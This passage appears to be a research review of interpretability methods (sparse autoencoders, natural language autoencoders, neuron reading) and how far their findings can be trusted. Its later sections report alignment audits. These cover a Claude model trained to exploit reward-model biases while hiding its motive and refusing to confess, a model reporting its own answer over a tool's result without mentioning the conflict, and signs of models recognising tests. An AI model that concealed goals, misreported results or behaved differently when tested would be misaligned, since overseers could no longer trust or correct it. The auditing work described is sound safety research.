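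They also tested whether the lists of promoted words are accurate. They deleted a feature with a coherent list on a text where it fired strongly, and measured the change in the score of its most promoted word. As a control, they deleted another feature from the same layer that fired at the same position and was matched for strength. Deleting the feature with the coherent list made the bigger difference in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. The typical change was 0.8 to 7.1 points, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the control. So a coherent list of promoted words is good evidence about what a feature does, at least where it fires most strongly. Someone browsing features with access to the model can run the same check on one feature at a time.

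### Does the structure belong to the model?

#### Readable features in random networks

Suppose a label is right about when its feature fires. The pattern may still come from the text or the SAE instead of anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They used the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared four things:

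- the ordinary trained model
- a model with every weight randomised
- a model with random weights everywhere except in the tables that convert words to and from numbers
- a control in which every token became fresh random noise each time, so that even the same word never looked the same twice

They also included untrained versions of the models. For each SAE, they sampled 100 features, had a large Llama model label them, and scored the labels by fuzzing.

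In the largest model, label scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored about as well as guessing. The gap between trained and randomised versions was wider in small models. This fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that label scores separated trained from randomised one-layer models.

Random networks can have readable features because their input is already structured. Suppose a text is a sparse mixture of many things, with a short list $z$ of what is present and a table $D$ of directions, so that the model's input is $x = Dz$. A layer that multiplies by random weights $W$ gives

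$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but the list $z$ hasn't, and an SAE can still recover it. Real networks are more complicated than one multiplication. Heap and colleagues found that small random networks with nonlinear steps also preserved this structure and sometimes seemed to sharpen it, but the researchers leave open whether preserving or sharpening matters more in full-size models.

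However, Heap and colleagues found that the features differed in how many different tokens they responded to. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract things. In the random models, features in every layer mostly responded to one token or a few. A feature for the word "Monday" and a feature for missed deadlines get the same fuzzing score if their labels are equally accurate.

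Other researchers had found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. The main lesson for someone reading a dashboard is to check how many different words activate the feature. If only one word does, the feature shows that the model can tell that word from others, which a random network can also do. If a feature fires on "late", "overdue" and "I'll send it tomorrow, I promise", the text alone is less likely to explain it. This is a rule of thumb, and Heap and colleagues describe their own measure of abstractness as preliminary.

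#### SAEs that miss most known features

No correct list of features exists for real models, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial data from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four popular SAE designs on the data and gave each the correct dictionary size and number of active features, which nobody knows for a real model.

Explained variance, the usual measure of success, is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. When all the features were equally common, three of the four designs found almost none of the true features, even though they reached an explained variance of about 0.67, which would normally be considered fairly good. One of them, BatchTopK, had a direction close to the true one (a cosine similarity above 0.8) for just 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth design, TopK,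 which allows a fixed number of active features for every input, recovered 99.9%.

Korznikov and colleagues then made some features much rarer than others, which is closer to real text. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7–9%, or roughly 220 to 290 of them. The recovered features were almost all among the most common. If real dictionaries behave like this, browsing is a poor way to find rare features.

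The artificial features occurred independently of each other, which real concepts don't. Korznikov and colleagues argue that real data would only be harder, and TopK again did better on a separate benchmark with correlated features. But the advantage disappeared on a real language model. It is also unclear whether a language model's activity is made of thousands of random directions. So the 7–9% isn't an estimate of what share of Gemma's concepts are in its dictionaries. The result does show that a dictionary can reconstruct activity well while missing most of the true features.

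The result has little bearing on features that somebody has read and tested. A dictionary that contains 8% of the true features can still be useful if the reader knows which of its features are real. The result mostly weakens arguments from absence, such as concluding that a model has no feature for deception because nobody could find one.

#### SAEs with random parts

In the other half of the study, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on the real activity of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, and compared them with three versions in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. In the first, the decoder (the directions that the features add) stayed random. In the second, called soft-frozen, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. In the third, the encoder weights, which determine what each feature responds to,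 stayed random, and training changed only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

They scored all the versions on how well the best single feature separated concepts such as topic or sentiment (probing), and on whether changing features could edit one fact and leave others alone (editing). A good edit might put Paris in Japan while people there still speak French. These are their averages over three training runs for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

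| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Label scores were close too, at 0.88 for the soft-frozen version and 0.90 for the fully trained one. The partly random versions had readable features, including ones for future events and deadlines, and for kindness. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual scores can't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They describe this as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

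The full comparison is more favorable to trained SAEs than the headline numbers are. No single random version matched the trained SAE on everything. The random decoder came closest on probing but was far behind on editing, while the soft-frozen version did well on editing but worse on probing. Across all layers and models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

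"Random" also needs qualification, because a label describes when a feature fires, and the encoder controls that. In the versions with a random or soft-frozen decoder, the encoder learned from real data, so it isn't surprising that the features had clear labels. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of the features had label scores above 0.7.

The soft-frozen directions were also freer than they sound. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point $r$ can be written as

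$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,t$$

where $t$ can be any direction at right angles to $r$. In Gemma's space of 2,304 dimensions, almost any concept is nearly at right angles to $r$. The SAE could therefore tilt each feature until it had a similarity of about 0.6 with a useful concept, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. A similarity of 0.6 is about what Chanin and colleagues' main "starts with S" feature had with the probe for that letter. However, Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a tilt of only about 0.31. Probing fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68, so even small tilts are enough for most of the score.

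So a dashboard page with a clear theme and a good score might well have looked the same if the SAE had learned much less. Testing the reading on new texts could confirm that the feature fires as described, which may be all the reader needs. But it wouldn't settle whether the model uses the feature's direction or whether that direction is one of many that happen to pick out the same texts.

#### Whether a second SAE finds the same features

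One way to check whether an SAE's features reflect the model's structure or an accident of training is to train a second SAE from a different random start and compare the two sets of features. Korznikov and colleagues cite work by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, who found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. Earlier research on dictionary learning had shown that the problem often has no unique solution. Two dictionaries can rebuild the same activity about equally well while dividing it differently, as one person might sort animals by species and another by habitat.

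Average scores don't show whether separate training runs find the same features. Across Korznikov and colleagues' three runs, the fully trained SAE's explained variance varied by about 0.001 and its probing score by about 0.03, so the runs were equally good on average, but their individual features could still differ. The paper's artificial data suggests when to expect agreement. Two runs that each recover 99.9% of the same true features must agree almost completely, while two that each recover 8%, mostly the common ones, could agree on those and differ on nearly everything else.

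Instability is a serious problem for anyone who treats a dictionary as a list of the model's concepts, but less serious for someone with one tested finding. If a "fake content" feature leads someone to show that a model behaves differently when it represents a scenario as staged, that result doesn't depend on whether another SAE has the feature. Finding the feature in two dictionaries is still some evidence that it isn't an accident, but its absence from the second is weaker evidence against it, since that dictionary may have split the same information among several features.

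#### Knockoffs and false discoveries

Statisticians in fields such as genetics have long had to deal with chance findings among thousands of candidates. One of their tools is the knockoff, a fake copy of a variable. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied knockoffs to SAE features for the task of telling positive film reviews from negative ones.

The model was Pythia 70M, and the SAE had 32,768 features. Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activity and ran them on 4,096 sentences from reviews. He then made a knockoff of each feature. A knockoff has the same pattern of correlations with the other features as the original, but it is built without looking at whether a review is positive, so it can't carry any extra information about that. A classifier saw all 1,024 columns, the real features and the fakes. Each feature's result is the size of its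 own weight $\beta_j$ minus the size of its knockoff's weight $\tilde\beta_j$:

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

A useless feature is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. So the number of features that lose by some margin $t$ estimates how many of those that win by $t$ did so through luck. The method picks the smallest margin for which

$$\frac{1 + \text{number with } W_j \le -t}{\text{number with } W_j \ge t} \le 0.1$$

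Enkhbayar's margin was 0.158, and 129 features exceeded it. By the formula, at most 11 can have lost by that much or more. He expects at most 10% of the 129, or about 13, to be false discoveries.

The guarantee depends on the knockoffs being good imitations of the real features. Enkhbayar drew them from a bell curve, though SAE features are often exactly zero, and he reports no test on fresh reviews. He also overstates his result by calling the other 75% of features noise. They showed no detectable link to film sentiment, but a feature for tax law would fail the same test and could still be real. Features that scored far below their knockoffs aren't necessarily misleading either, because some are expected to do so by chance.

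Knockoffs limit the false positives that come from searching through many features, a problem that a careful reader can miss when testing one label at a time. But they need labelled data, and they test only whether a feature is related to a concept someone has already chosen. They can't show that an automatic label is right, or help with a feature that nobody has a concept for yet.

### Checks for a browser, from cheapest to most expensive

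Some of these tests take a minute and others take days of computing, so the order matters. If a reading takes ten minutes, a test takes eight hours and one reading in five is correct, it takes about 41 hours on average to find and confirm a correct one. Suppose a ten-minute check keeps all the correct readings and rejects three quarters of the wrong ones. Making and checking five readings then takes about 1.7 hours and leaves, on average, one correct reading and one wrong one. Testing both takes 16 hours, for a total of about 18, less than half the time needed without the check.

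The times below are rough estimates for someone who can already run the model, except for the training time, which comes from Korznikov and colleagues.

| Check | What it can catch | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Count the different words on which the feature fires | Features for a single word, which random networks also have | 1 minute |
| Read 20 firings chosen at random from the whole range | Labels that fit only the strongest examples | 5 minutes |
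| Write the label down, then type ten new texts that should activate the feature and a few near misses that shouldn't | Missed cases and labels that are too broad | 10 minutes |
| Look for the same concept in another dictionary for the same layer, and on another collection of text | Accidents of one SAE or one kind of text | 20 minutes |
| Delete the feature where it fires and compare the effect with deleting another feature of the same strength | Promoted words that don't reflect what the feature does | 1 hour |
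| Have a language model write test texts from the examples, without seeing the label | Missed cases the reader wouldn't think of | An afternoon to set up, then minutes |
| Collect labelled examples, and compare the feature with a simple probe and with knockoffs | Matches by chance, and findings that didn't need an SAE | A day or two |
| Mix in dashboards from a random network and label them all without knowing which are which | Readers who find a pattern in everything | Several days |
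| Train a second SAE and the three partly random versions | Structure that comes from the method | About 48 hours on one high-end GPU |

How far down the list a researcher needs to go depends on the claim. Someone who wants an idea to test can stop after typing the ten texts. To claim that a feature changes the model's answers, a researcher needs to delete the feature or steer with it. To claim that the model learned a concept in training, a researcher needs to compare it with a random network, because a random network can also produce a readable page.

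## Whether browsing finds what other methods miss

Browsing is worth doing for its discoveries only if they are real and simpler methods would miss them or take much longer to find them. A researcher can find a feature that fires exactly where its label predicts and still learn nothing they couldn't have learned from an hour of reading the model's answers. How researchers made each discovery also matters, because people often credit browsing with discoveries that came from ranking features against a question chosen in advance.

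### Known and unknown concepts

SAEs have lost to simple methods in large tests, yet they have also led researchers to surprising results. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) try to explain both in *Position*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference. They point out that the tests SAEs lost start from a concept someone has already named, as when a researcher wants to know whether a text mentions dogs or wants the model to flatter users more. Where SAEs did well, researchers were looking for the concept, for example by asking what popular headlines have in common. The paper concludes that SAEs may be a poor choice for acting on known concepts but are powerful tools for discovering unknown ones.

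They use "unknown" in a narrow sense. Everyone knows what surprise is, but a researcher may not know that surprising headlines get more clicks.

SAEs can be expected to do worse on known concepts because they lose information. Suppose $x$ is the model's activity on a text, $f(x)$ is the list of feature strengths, and $h$ is a classifier that uses those strengths to decide whether the text is about dogs. Then $h(f(x))$ is also a classifier of $x$, so the best classifier that uses the activity can't be worse than the best one that uses the features, and it will often be better. This argument is about the best possible classifiers, so a probe on a few features could still have done better when training examples were scarce. Kantamneni and colleagues tested that case and found no meaningful gain.

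For steering, the main alternative to SAE features is prompting. Developers train chat models to follow instructions, so asking for a concept usually works. Peng and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark by Wu and others that used 500 concepts. Prompting and fine-tuning both steered the model better than SAE features did, and four simple methods were better than the SAE at detecting the concepts.

Discovery is harder for the simple methods. A classifier trained on headlines may predict clicks well, but it produces a single direction that is hard to interpret. An SAE produces many candidate features that can be labelled, and a program can pick out those that predict clicks. In 2025, Rajiv Movva and others trained an SAE on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes for a whole text. They selected the features that predicted a target such as engagement and had a language model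 label them. Each label became a hypothesis of the form "headlines about this get more clicks". The method produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic modelling, counting word sequences or skipping the SAE, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

That is good evidence for SAEs because it compares them with other methods on discovery itself. But Movva helped write both the study and the position paper that relies on it, so a comparison by someone with no stake in the method would be stronger evidence.

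Peng and colleagues also argue that unreliable features do less harm in discovery than in classification. Once a researcher has a candidate concept, a person or a language model can mark which headlines contain it, and the researcher no longer needs the SAE. A feature that fires on only half the relevant headlines can therefore still lead to a correct hypothesis, though it would directly harm a classifier that relied on it.

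In a large dictionary, some features will match clicks by chance, so the researcher needs to test them on headlines that played no part in the selection. The check also can't recover a concept that the dictionary lacks, or one whose feature fires so inconsistently that it never ranks high enough for anyone to look at.

The distinction between known and unknown concepts fits most of the evidence, with exceptions in both directions. Peng and colleagues themselves cite promising work on known concepts, such as removing concepts from image generators. Google DeepMind mentions a study in which SAEs seemed better for detecting personal information, though not when the text was only in English. In the other direction, SAE features turned up the mislabelled grammar sentences and the telltale full stops in AI writing, which were unknown concepts at the time, but Kantamneni and colleagues then got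 similar results with ordinary classifiers.

The argument also supports SAEs more than it supports browsing. Peng and colleagues' examples start with a question, such as which headlines people click or how a model finds a rhyme. Answering such a question is closer to looking something up than to opening random dashboards.

### Names the model recognises

One well-known discovery seems to have begun without a precise question. In an account Google DeepMind calls stylised, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando were using SAEs to study hallucination, where a model confidently makes things up. They "stumbled across" some features that seemed to fire on a name only if the model could recall facts about it, and others that seemed to fire only if it couldn't.

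*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature in Gemma 2 2B that fires on LeBron James, San Francisco and the film *12 Angry Men*. Another fires on made-up examples, including a basketball player called Wilson Brown, a film called *20 Angry Men* and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine".

The method in the paper is a search. The researchers collected players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and asked the model for facts about each. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the names in between. For each feature $j$ and each type of name $t$, they computed a separation score, the share of known names on which the feature fires minus the share of unknown ones:

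$$s_{j,t} = f^{\text{known}}_{j,t} - f^{\text{unknown}}_{j,t}$$

They then chose the feature whose lowest score across the four types was highest. A feature that scored 0.95 on players but 0.1 on songs would rank below one that scored 0.6 on everything. They reversed the subtraction to find the feature for unknown names, and excluded features that fired on more than 2% of random tokens. The search covered every layer and didn't require anyone to read a dashboard, but someone first had to think of dividing names into known and unknown. If Google DeepMind's account is right, that idea came from noticing odd features, and the ranking then produced the result.

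The researchers asked the chat version of the model 100 questions about unknown names and counted how often it declined for lack of information. Turning up the unknown-name feature made it decline almost every time, for all four types of name, while turning up the known-name feature made it decline slightly less often. When they changed the model's weights so that nothing could write along the unknown-name direction, it declined far less. They also steered with ten random features as a control. In individual cases, the steered model invented details about Wilson Brown and refused to answer a question about a famous player.

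The steering was strong, about twice the size of the model's normal activity at those layers, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. But two further results make the interpretation more believable. Unknown-name features fired more often on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. Steering with the unknown-name feature also reduced attention to the name in the later parts of the model that normally retrieve facts about it, which suggests how the feature could stop the model from answering.

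Google DeepMind notes that there are many ways to find a direction that makes a model say it doesn't know. It finds this one interesting because the researchers selected features by whether the model could recall facts, not by whether it refused to answer. The features still controlled refusal in a chat model that had been trained further than the model used to train the SAEs.

A simpler method might have found the same thing. Ferrando and colleagues cite work by Gottesman and Geva, also from 2024, in which probes trained on a model's activity at a name helped predict how accurately the model would answer questions about it. With lists of known and unknown names, a researcher could also subtract the average activity on one list from the average on the other and steer the model with the difference. The main steering tests compare the features with random ones. This shows that the features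 do something specific, but not that an SAE was needed to find them. The SAE's main contribution was probably to give researchers the idea of comparing known and unknown names.

In the same paper, the researchers ranked features by how differently they responded before right and wrong answers, then looked up the Neuronpedia dashboard for the top one in an older Gemma chat model. This feature fires on text about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. Given one right answer and one wrong one, the feature alone ranked them correctly about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The dashboard helped explain the feature, but the researchers already knew that it predicted errors.

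### Four teams and a hidden goal

The best-known test of discovery is a 2025 audit by Samuel Marks and others, in which Anthropic had four human teams investigate a model with a hidden objective. The organisers knew the objective and the teams didn't, so chance and hindsight were less likely to make a finding look good.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic built the secret into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 in two steps. Anthropic first trained the model on invented documents about a research paper, supposedly from Oxford, on the biases of reward models, which score a chat model's answers during training. The invented paper listed 52 things that supposedly raise or lower every reward model's scores, such as chocolate in recipes (raises) and advice to see a doctor (lowers).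 Anthropic then trained the model to act on 47 of these while concealing why. To win, an auditor who notices one habit, such as adding chocolate to recipes, still has to find the motive that connects them all, which is to exploit the reward model's known errors.

Three of the four teams succeeded, according to the United Nations University, which credits SAEs with helping to link the model's odd behaviour to training documents about reward-model biases. Four teams are too few to measure how much the features contributed, and the training documents were a large part of the solution. Google DeepMind praised the audit but noted that a small fraction of the documents in the researchers' dataset were obviously suspicious, so some solutions amounted to "a fancy semantic search". A semantic search finds documents by meaning instead of exact wording and needs no access to the model's internals. Google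 DeepMind doubts that this would work on a real hidden goal.

Later experiments with AI agents as auditors support that doubt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents had previously solved the audit when they had an SAE trained on the same text as the model, including the invented documents, but failed when the SAE's training text left those documents out. An auditor who had the documents could search them directly, and one who didn't would have an SAE that lacked a clear feature for the secret.

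The tests on artificial data suggested that SAEs tend to miss rare concepts. A motive that a model learned from a few documents, or by combining hints from many, may therefore have no feature to find.

### Prose in place of feature lists

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' alternative, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), has no fixed dictionary. It turns the model's activity into a few paragraphs of English and back, instead of into a list of features and back as an SAE does. This is the method yogesh criticised. One of its lead authors is Kantamneni, who also led the study of SAE probes on 113 datasets.

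It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer, $V$, receives the model's activity $h$ at one token and writes an explanation. The reconstructor, $R$, sees only the explanation and tries to rebuild the activity. Training reduces the average squared error:

$$L = \lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary supervised training. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when the reconstructor can rebuild the activity more accurately from its explanation.

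This formula doesn't require the text to make sense, so the two parts could develop a private code. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both parts on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of ordinary passages. This alone reached an explained variance of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A further penalty helped keep the text readable. Paraphrasing the explanations, translating them into French or shuffling their points made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so the information seems to be in the meaning of the words.

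#### What it turned up in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one transcript, the model replied in Russian to a distressed user who had mentioned vodka. The NLA explanations referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the explanations mentioned the right language long before the model used it. The researchers suspected faulty training examples, with the prompt translated into English but the answer left in the original language, and they found such examples.

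Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say it is hard to imagine what question they could have asked with a more targeted tool to learn this. The explanations showed that the model had formed a view about the user's native language, which the transcript alone doesn't reveal. But the practical discovery was the faulty data, and it isn't clear that finding it required an NLA. Someone who knew only that the model answered English messages in Russian could have searched the training data for English prompts with Russian answers.

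In another case, automated tests showed that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored a tool's result. The researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 instead of the correct sum, 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. References to deception appeared only at the misreported answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. They then traced the computation through SAE features, some for numbers ending in 91 and others for numbers ending in 92. The result supported the claim that the model had relied on an answer it worked out beforehand. Here, features were useful for checking a specific hypothesis.

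The researchers also looked for signs that the model recognised when it was being tested. The model never said so in tests of whether it would take destructive actions while coding, but Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plainer account of the work, reports such signs in 16% of them. The figure was 26% on a popular coding benchmark and under 1% in ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data.

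These percentages depend on how the researchers counted transcripts. They took explanations at 50 random points in each transcript and counted the transcript if a grader flagged any of them. If the grader wrongly flagged one explanation in 1,000, about 5% of transcripts would count by mistake, and if it wrongly flagged one in 100, about 40% would. The low figure for ordinary conversations suggests that false alarms were rare, at least on that kind of text. The measure also rose and fell as expected when the researchers steered the model towards or away from recognising tests, and it tended to fall when they rewrote test questions to look like ordinary requests. But it can miss cases where the model suspects a test. In a blackmail test, the model openly stated this suspicion more often than it appeared in the explanations.

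Asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test takes fewer resources than using NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this might work too. They prefer NLAs because the model might work out something it hadn't noticed during the conversation, or might lie. Both are good reasons, but they don't show how often the two methods would disagree.

#### Explanations that are wrong

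NLA explanations often contain false claims, and the researchers warn readers to be sceptical of any individual claim. An explanation might state that a text contains the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" when it doesn't. One explanation of a passage about Korean royal records named a source that the passage never mentions. The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, so more training of this kind doesn't seem to remove them.

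Claims about a text's general theme are more often right than claims about its details, and claims that recur at several nearby tokens are more often right than those that appear once. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes and try to confirm them by other methods. But they could measure accuracy only for claims about the text itself. A claim that the model suspects a trick can't be checked against the text, and a rule that works for claims about a passage's subject may not work for claims about the model's reasoning.

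The starting summaries are another reason for caution. The researchers asked Claude to describe what a language model reading the passage "must be 'thinking about'", and they acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. Claude could only guess, so the verbalizer learned to write confident reports of a model's thoughts from guesses. The verbalizer is also a full language model, so it could infer something from the activity that the original model never worked out. An SAE is much less able to do this because its encoder is so simple.

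The amount of text NLAs produce limits how they can be used for browsing. Each explanation takes about 500 tokens, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce about five million tokens, far more than anyone will read. Neuronpedia hosts an interactive version for several open models, where visitors can read explanations much as they read dashboards. They have to judge which sentences in a fluent explanation are true, rather than guess what twenty passages have in common.

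### Agents with different tools

To compare the methods, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the 2025 audit, this time with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. The agent could always talk to the model, and the researchers varied its other tools. They trained both the NLA and the SAE only on general text, without the invented documents. The agent succeeded if its report identified the motive behind the odd habits.

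| Training data the agent could search | Without an NLA or SAE | With an NLA | With an SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Under 3% | 12–15% | Under 3% |
| Early training text, including the invented documents | Did well | No benefit | No reliable gain |
| Data from all stages of training | Did worse than with early text alone | Improved | No reliable gain |

Without training data, the NLA raised the agent's win rate from almost zero to about one in seven. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's explanations along the answer, and found some that described the habit as a known bias of reward models. The SAE had features for particular habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects them.

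This result is hard to reconcile with Peng and colleagues' distinction. Nobody told the agent what to look for, so the motive was an unknown concept in their sense, yet the SAE didn't help. A possible defence is that the SAE hadn't been trained on text about the motive, whereas Movva and others trained theirs on the same kind of text they wanted to explain. In that case, the distinction needs the further condition that the SAE's training text covers the thing to be discovered.

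The agent with only the early training text did best without interpretability tools. It often searched for "reward model" or a similar term and found the invented documents almost immediately, and the researchers say the NLA was almost a distraction. Agents that could search more data did worse because they seemed to assume that the problem came from a later stage of training and mostly looked there. So when an auditor has the right documents, other methods should be compared against simply reading them.

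The NLA result has some weaknesses. The NLA started as a copy of the model with the secret, so it kept whatever that model had learned from the invented documents. Auditors could do the same with a real model, but the SAE lacked this source of information. The researchers also placed both tools at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs at a later layer didn't mention reward models at all, and a real auditor wouldn't know in advance which layer to choose. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to credit evidence from inside the model, which they thought earlier graders had undervalued.

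*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes another agent, with tools for chatting, analysing data and looking at internals. It solved the same audit 13% of the time under realistic conditions, and it commonly fixated on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. Just four independent runs would have had a 43% chance of producing at least one correct answer, so the agents probably tended to miss the same things, or the combining step failed to recognise some correct answers. People who browse features can also fixate on an early idea, and they usually work alone.

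One audit could favour a particular tool by accident, so Anthropic built AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours. It trained each behaviour into models in four different ways, and trained the models not to confess when asked. Looking at a model's internals sometimes helped the investigating agent, but the agent did best with tools that use only inputs and outputs. Models trained on invented documents were easier to audit than those trained on example conversations. The 2025 audit used invented documents, so its success may overstate how well the same tools would work on other hidden behaviours.

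In all these experiments the auditor had a goal, so none of them tests browsing without a question. AuditBench's models would suit such a test. Organisers could give people a few days with a model they don't know, without telling them that it has a hidden behaviour. Some would read feature dashboards, while others would only talk to the model. The organisers could then count how many in each group noticed the behaviour, and how many reported something that wasn't there.

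## The 2026 claim that careful reading makes most neurons clear

If quick reading of dashboards produces false stories, slower reading with better tools might get rid of them. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), by Nick Cammarata, makes the boldest claim of this kind. It argues that most neurons that seem to mix unrelated things have one main meaning. Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis. He had helped build the view it attacks. He co-wrote *Zoom In*, which made the cat-and-car neuron famous, and he started the OpenAI project that in 2023 could interpret almost none of the neurons in GPT-2 XL.

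If he is right, researchers can interpret a network's neurons directly, without an SAE. But his method asks people and AI models to look for what a neuron's examples have in common, and if they look hard enough, they may find a pattern that isn't there.

### One idea that spreads to its neighbours

Cammarata thinks that neurons usually start with one idea and spread to related ones, which he calls recursive generalization, whereas superposition would leave a neuron with a mixture of unrelated things. One language neuron he describes first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things, a pair of letters and home repairs.

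Some of Cammarata's evidence has little to do with careful reading. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original Inception v1 were easy to interpret. He retrained the network with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, while larger ones had neurons for particular cars. This suggests that the old design made many of the neurons hard to interpret, but it doesn't show that careful reading could have made sense of them. To test that, he retrained the original design and followed the least readable neurons he could find. He says they were spreading to related things in a reasonable way.

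He also withdraws a second example from *Zoom In*, in which a car feature appeared to spread across a set of dog neurons. He and Chris Olah had thought the network was storing the car feature there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination of dog neurons, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the structure they described.

### The cat-and-car neuron, step by step

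The neuron is number 55 in layer 4e of Inception v1. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes the 2020 description of the neuron as responding to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs". Researchers saw no reason to group cats with cars, so it became the standard example of a neuron that responds to an arbitrary mix of things.

For the new essay, Cammarata opened a grid of images he had seen hundreds of times and asked what one thing they might have in common. Within seconds he saw a V shape, which appears both in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle.

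The further images test the V reading better than the grid does, because he chose that reading to fit the grid. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, V-shaped flames and fox faces activate the neuron, while rounded shapes move its activation in the opposite direction. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. The Hindustan Times reports that a dobermann's face and a snail's shell don't activate it. The pool table is especially useful, since a neuron for cats and cars would not be expected to respond to one.

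The dobermann is less clear. Many dobermanns have pointed ears and a narrow muzzle, so if the neuron had fired, a reader could have counted the picture as another V. The cat legs in the old description raise the same problem, since many things besides two legs can make an upside-down V. These images would be stronger evidence if someone had written down what counts as a V before testing them.

Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that they share the V shape. A test could distinguish the two versions. A plain V drawn on a blank background should activate the neuron about as strongly as a cat's face does if the neuron detects only the shape, and less strongly if it detects cats and cars that have the shape. Olah and colleagues ran similar tests on their curve detectors.

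He told MIT Technology Review that he saw the V in about five seconds, after studying the model for thousands of hours. During those hours he had formed a belief that he now considers wrong, and he corrected it by asking a different question. How quickly he saw the V isn't evidence for the new reading, though, because the old one had seemed obvious too.

Cammarata reports that the question led him to over a hundred neurons in Inception v1 that each detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. He says he knows of nobody who had noticed them before. If other researchers confirm this, it will be a good example of open-ended reading finding something no one had thought to look for.

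### Where 1.7%, 70% and 90% come from

The most quoted comparison concerns GPT-2 XL. The 2023 project found about 1.7% of its neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, and Cammarata now estimates that about 70% have one main meaning. The two figures come from very different procedures:

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | All 307,200 | A random sample of 500 |
| Who wrote the readings | A language model, in an automatic process | Cammarata, working with modern AI tools |
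| What counted as success | A model's predictions from the label matched the neuron's activity well enough | The neuron has one main meaning, in Cammarata's estimate |
| Result | 1.7%, or about 5,200 neurons | About 70%, or about 350 neurons |

The sample of 500 neurons is large enough that chance alone would move a 70% result by only about four points either way. The change in criterion matters more. A neuron with one clear meaning could fail the 2023 test because its label was badly written, and a neuron could pass in 2026 with a description too vague to predict its activity. Since the model is the same in both years, researchers could separate these effects by scoring the new descriptions with the old method. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who calls the work an important update, points out that the jump from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison.

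The 90% figure is from a different model, Qwen3-32B, and Cammarata describes the audit as preliminary. The figure is a share of neuron poles. Neurons in many recent models can take large negative values as well as positive ones, and each sign is a pole. If 90% of poles have one main job, then between 80% and 90% of neurons have one main job at each pole, depending on how the unclear poles are distributed. The two jobs of such a neuron may still be unrelated.

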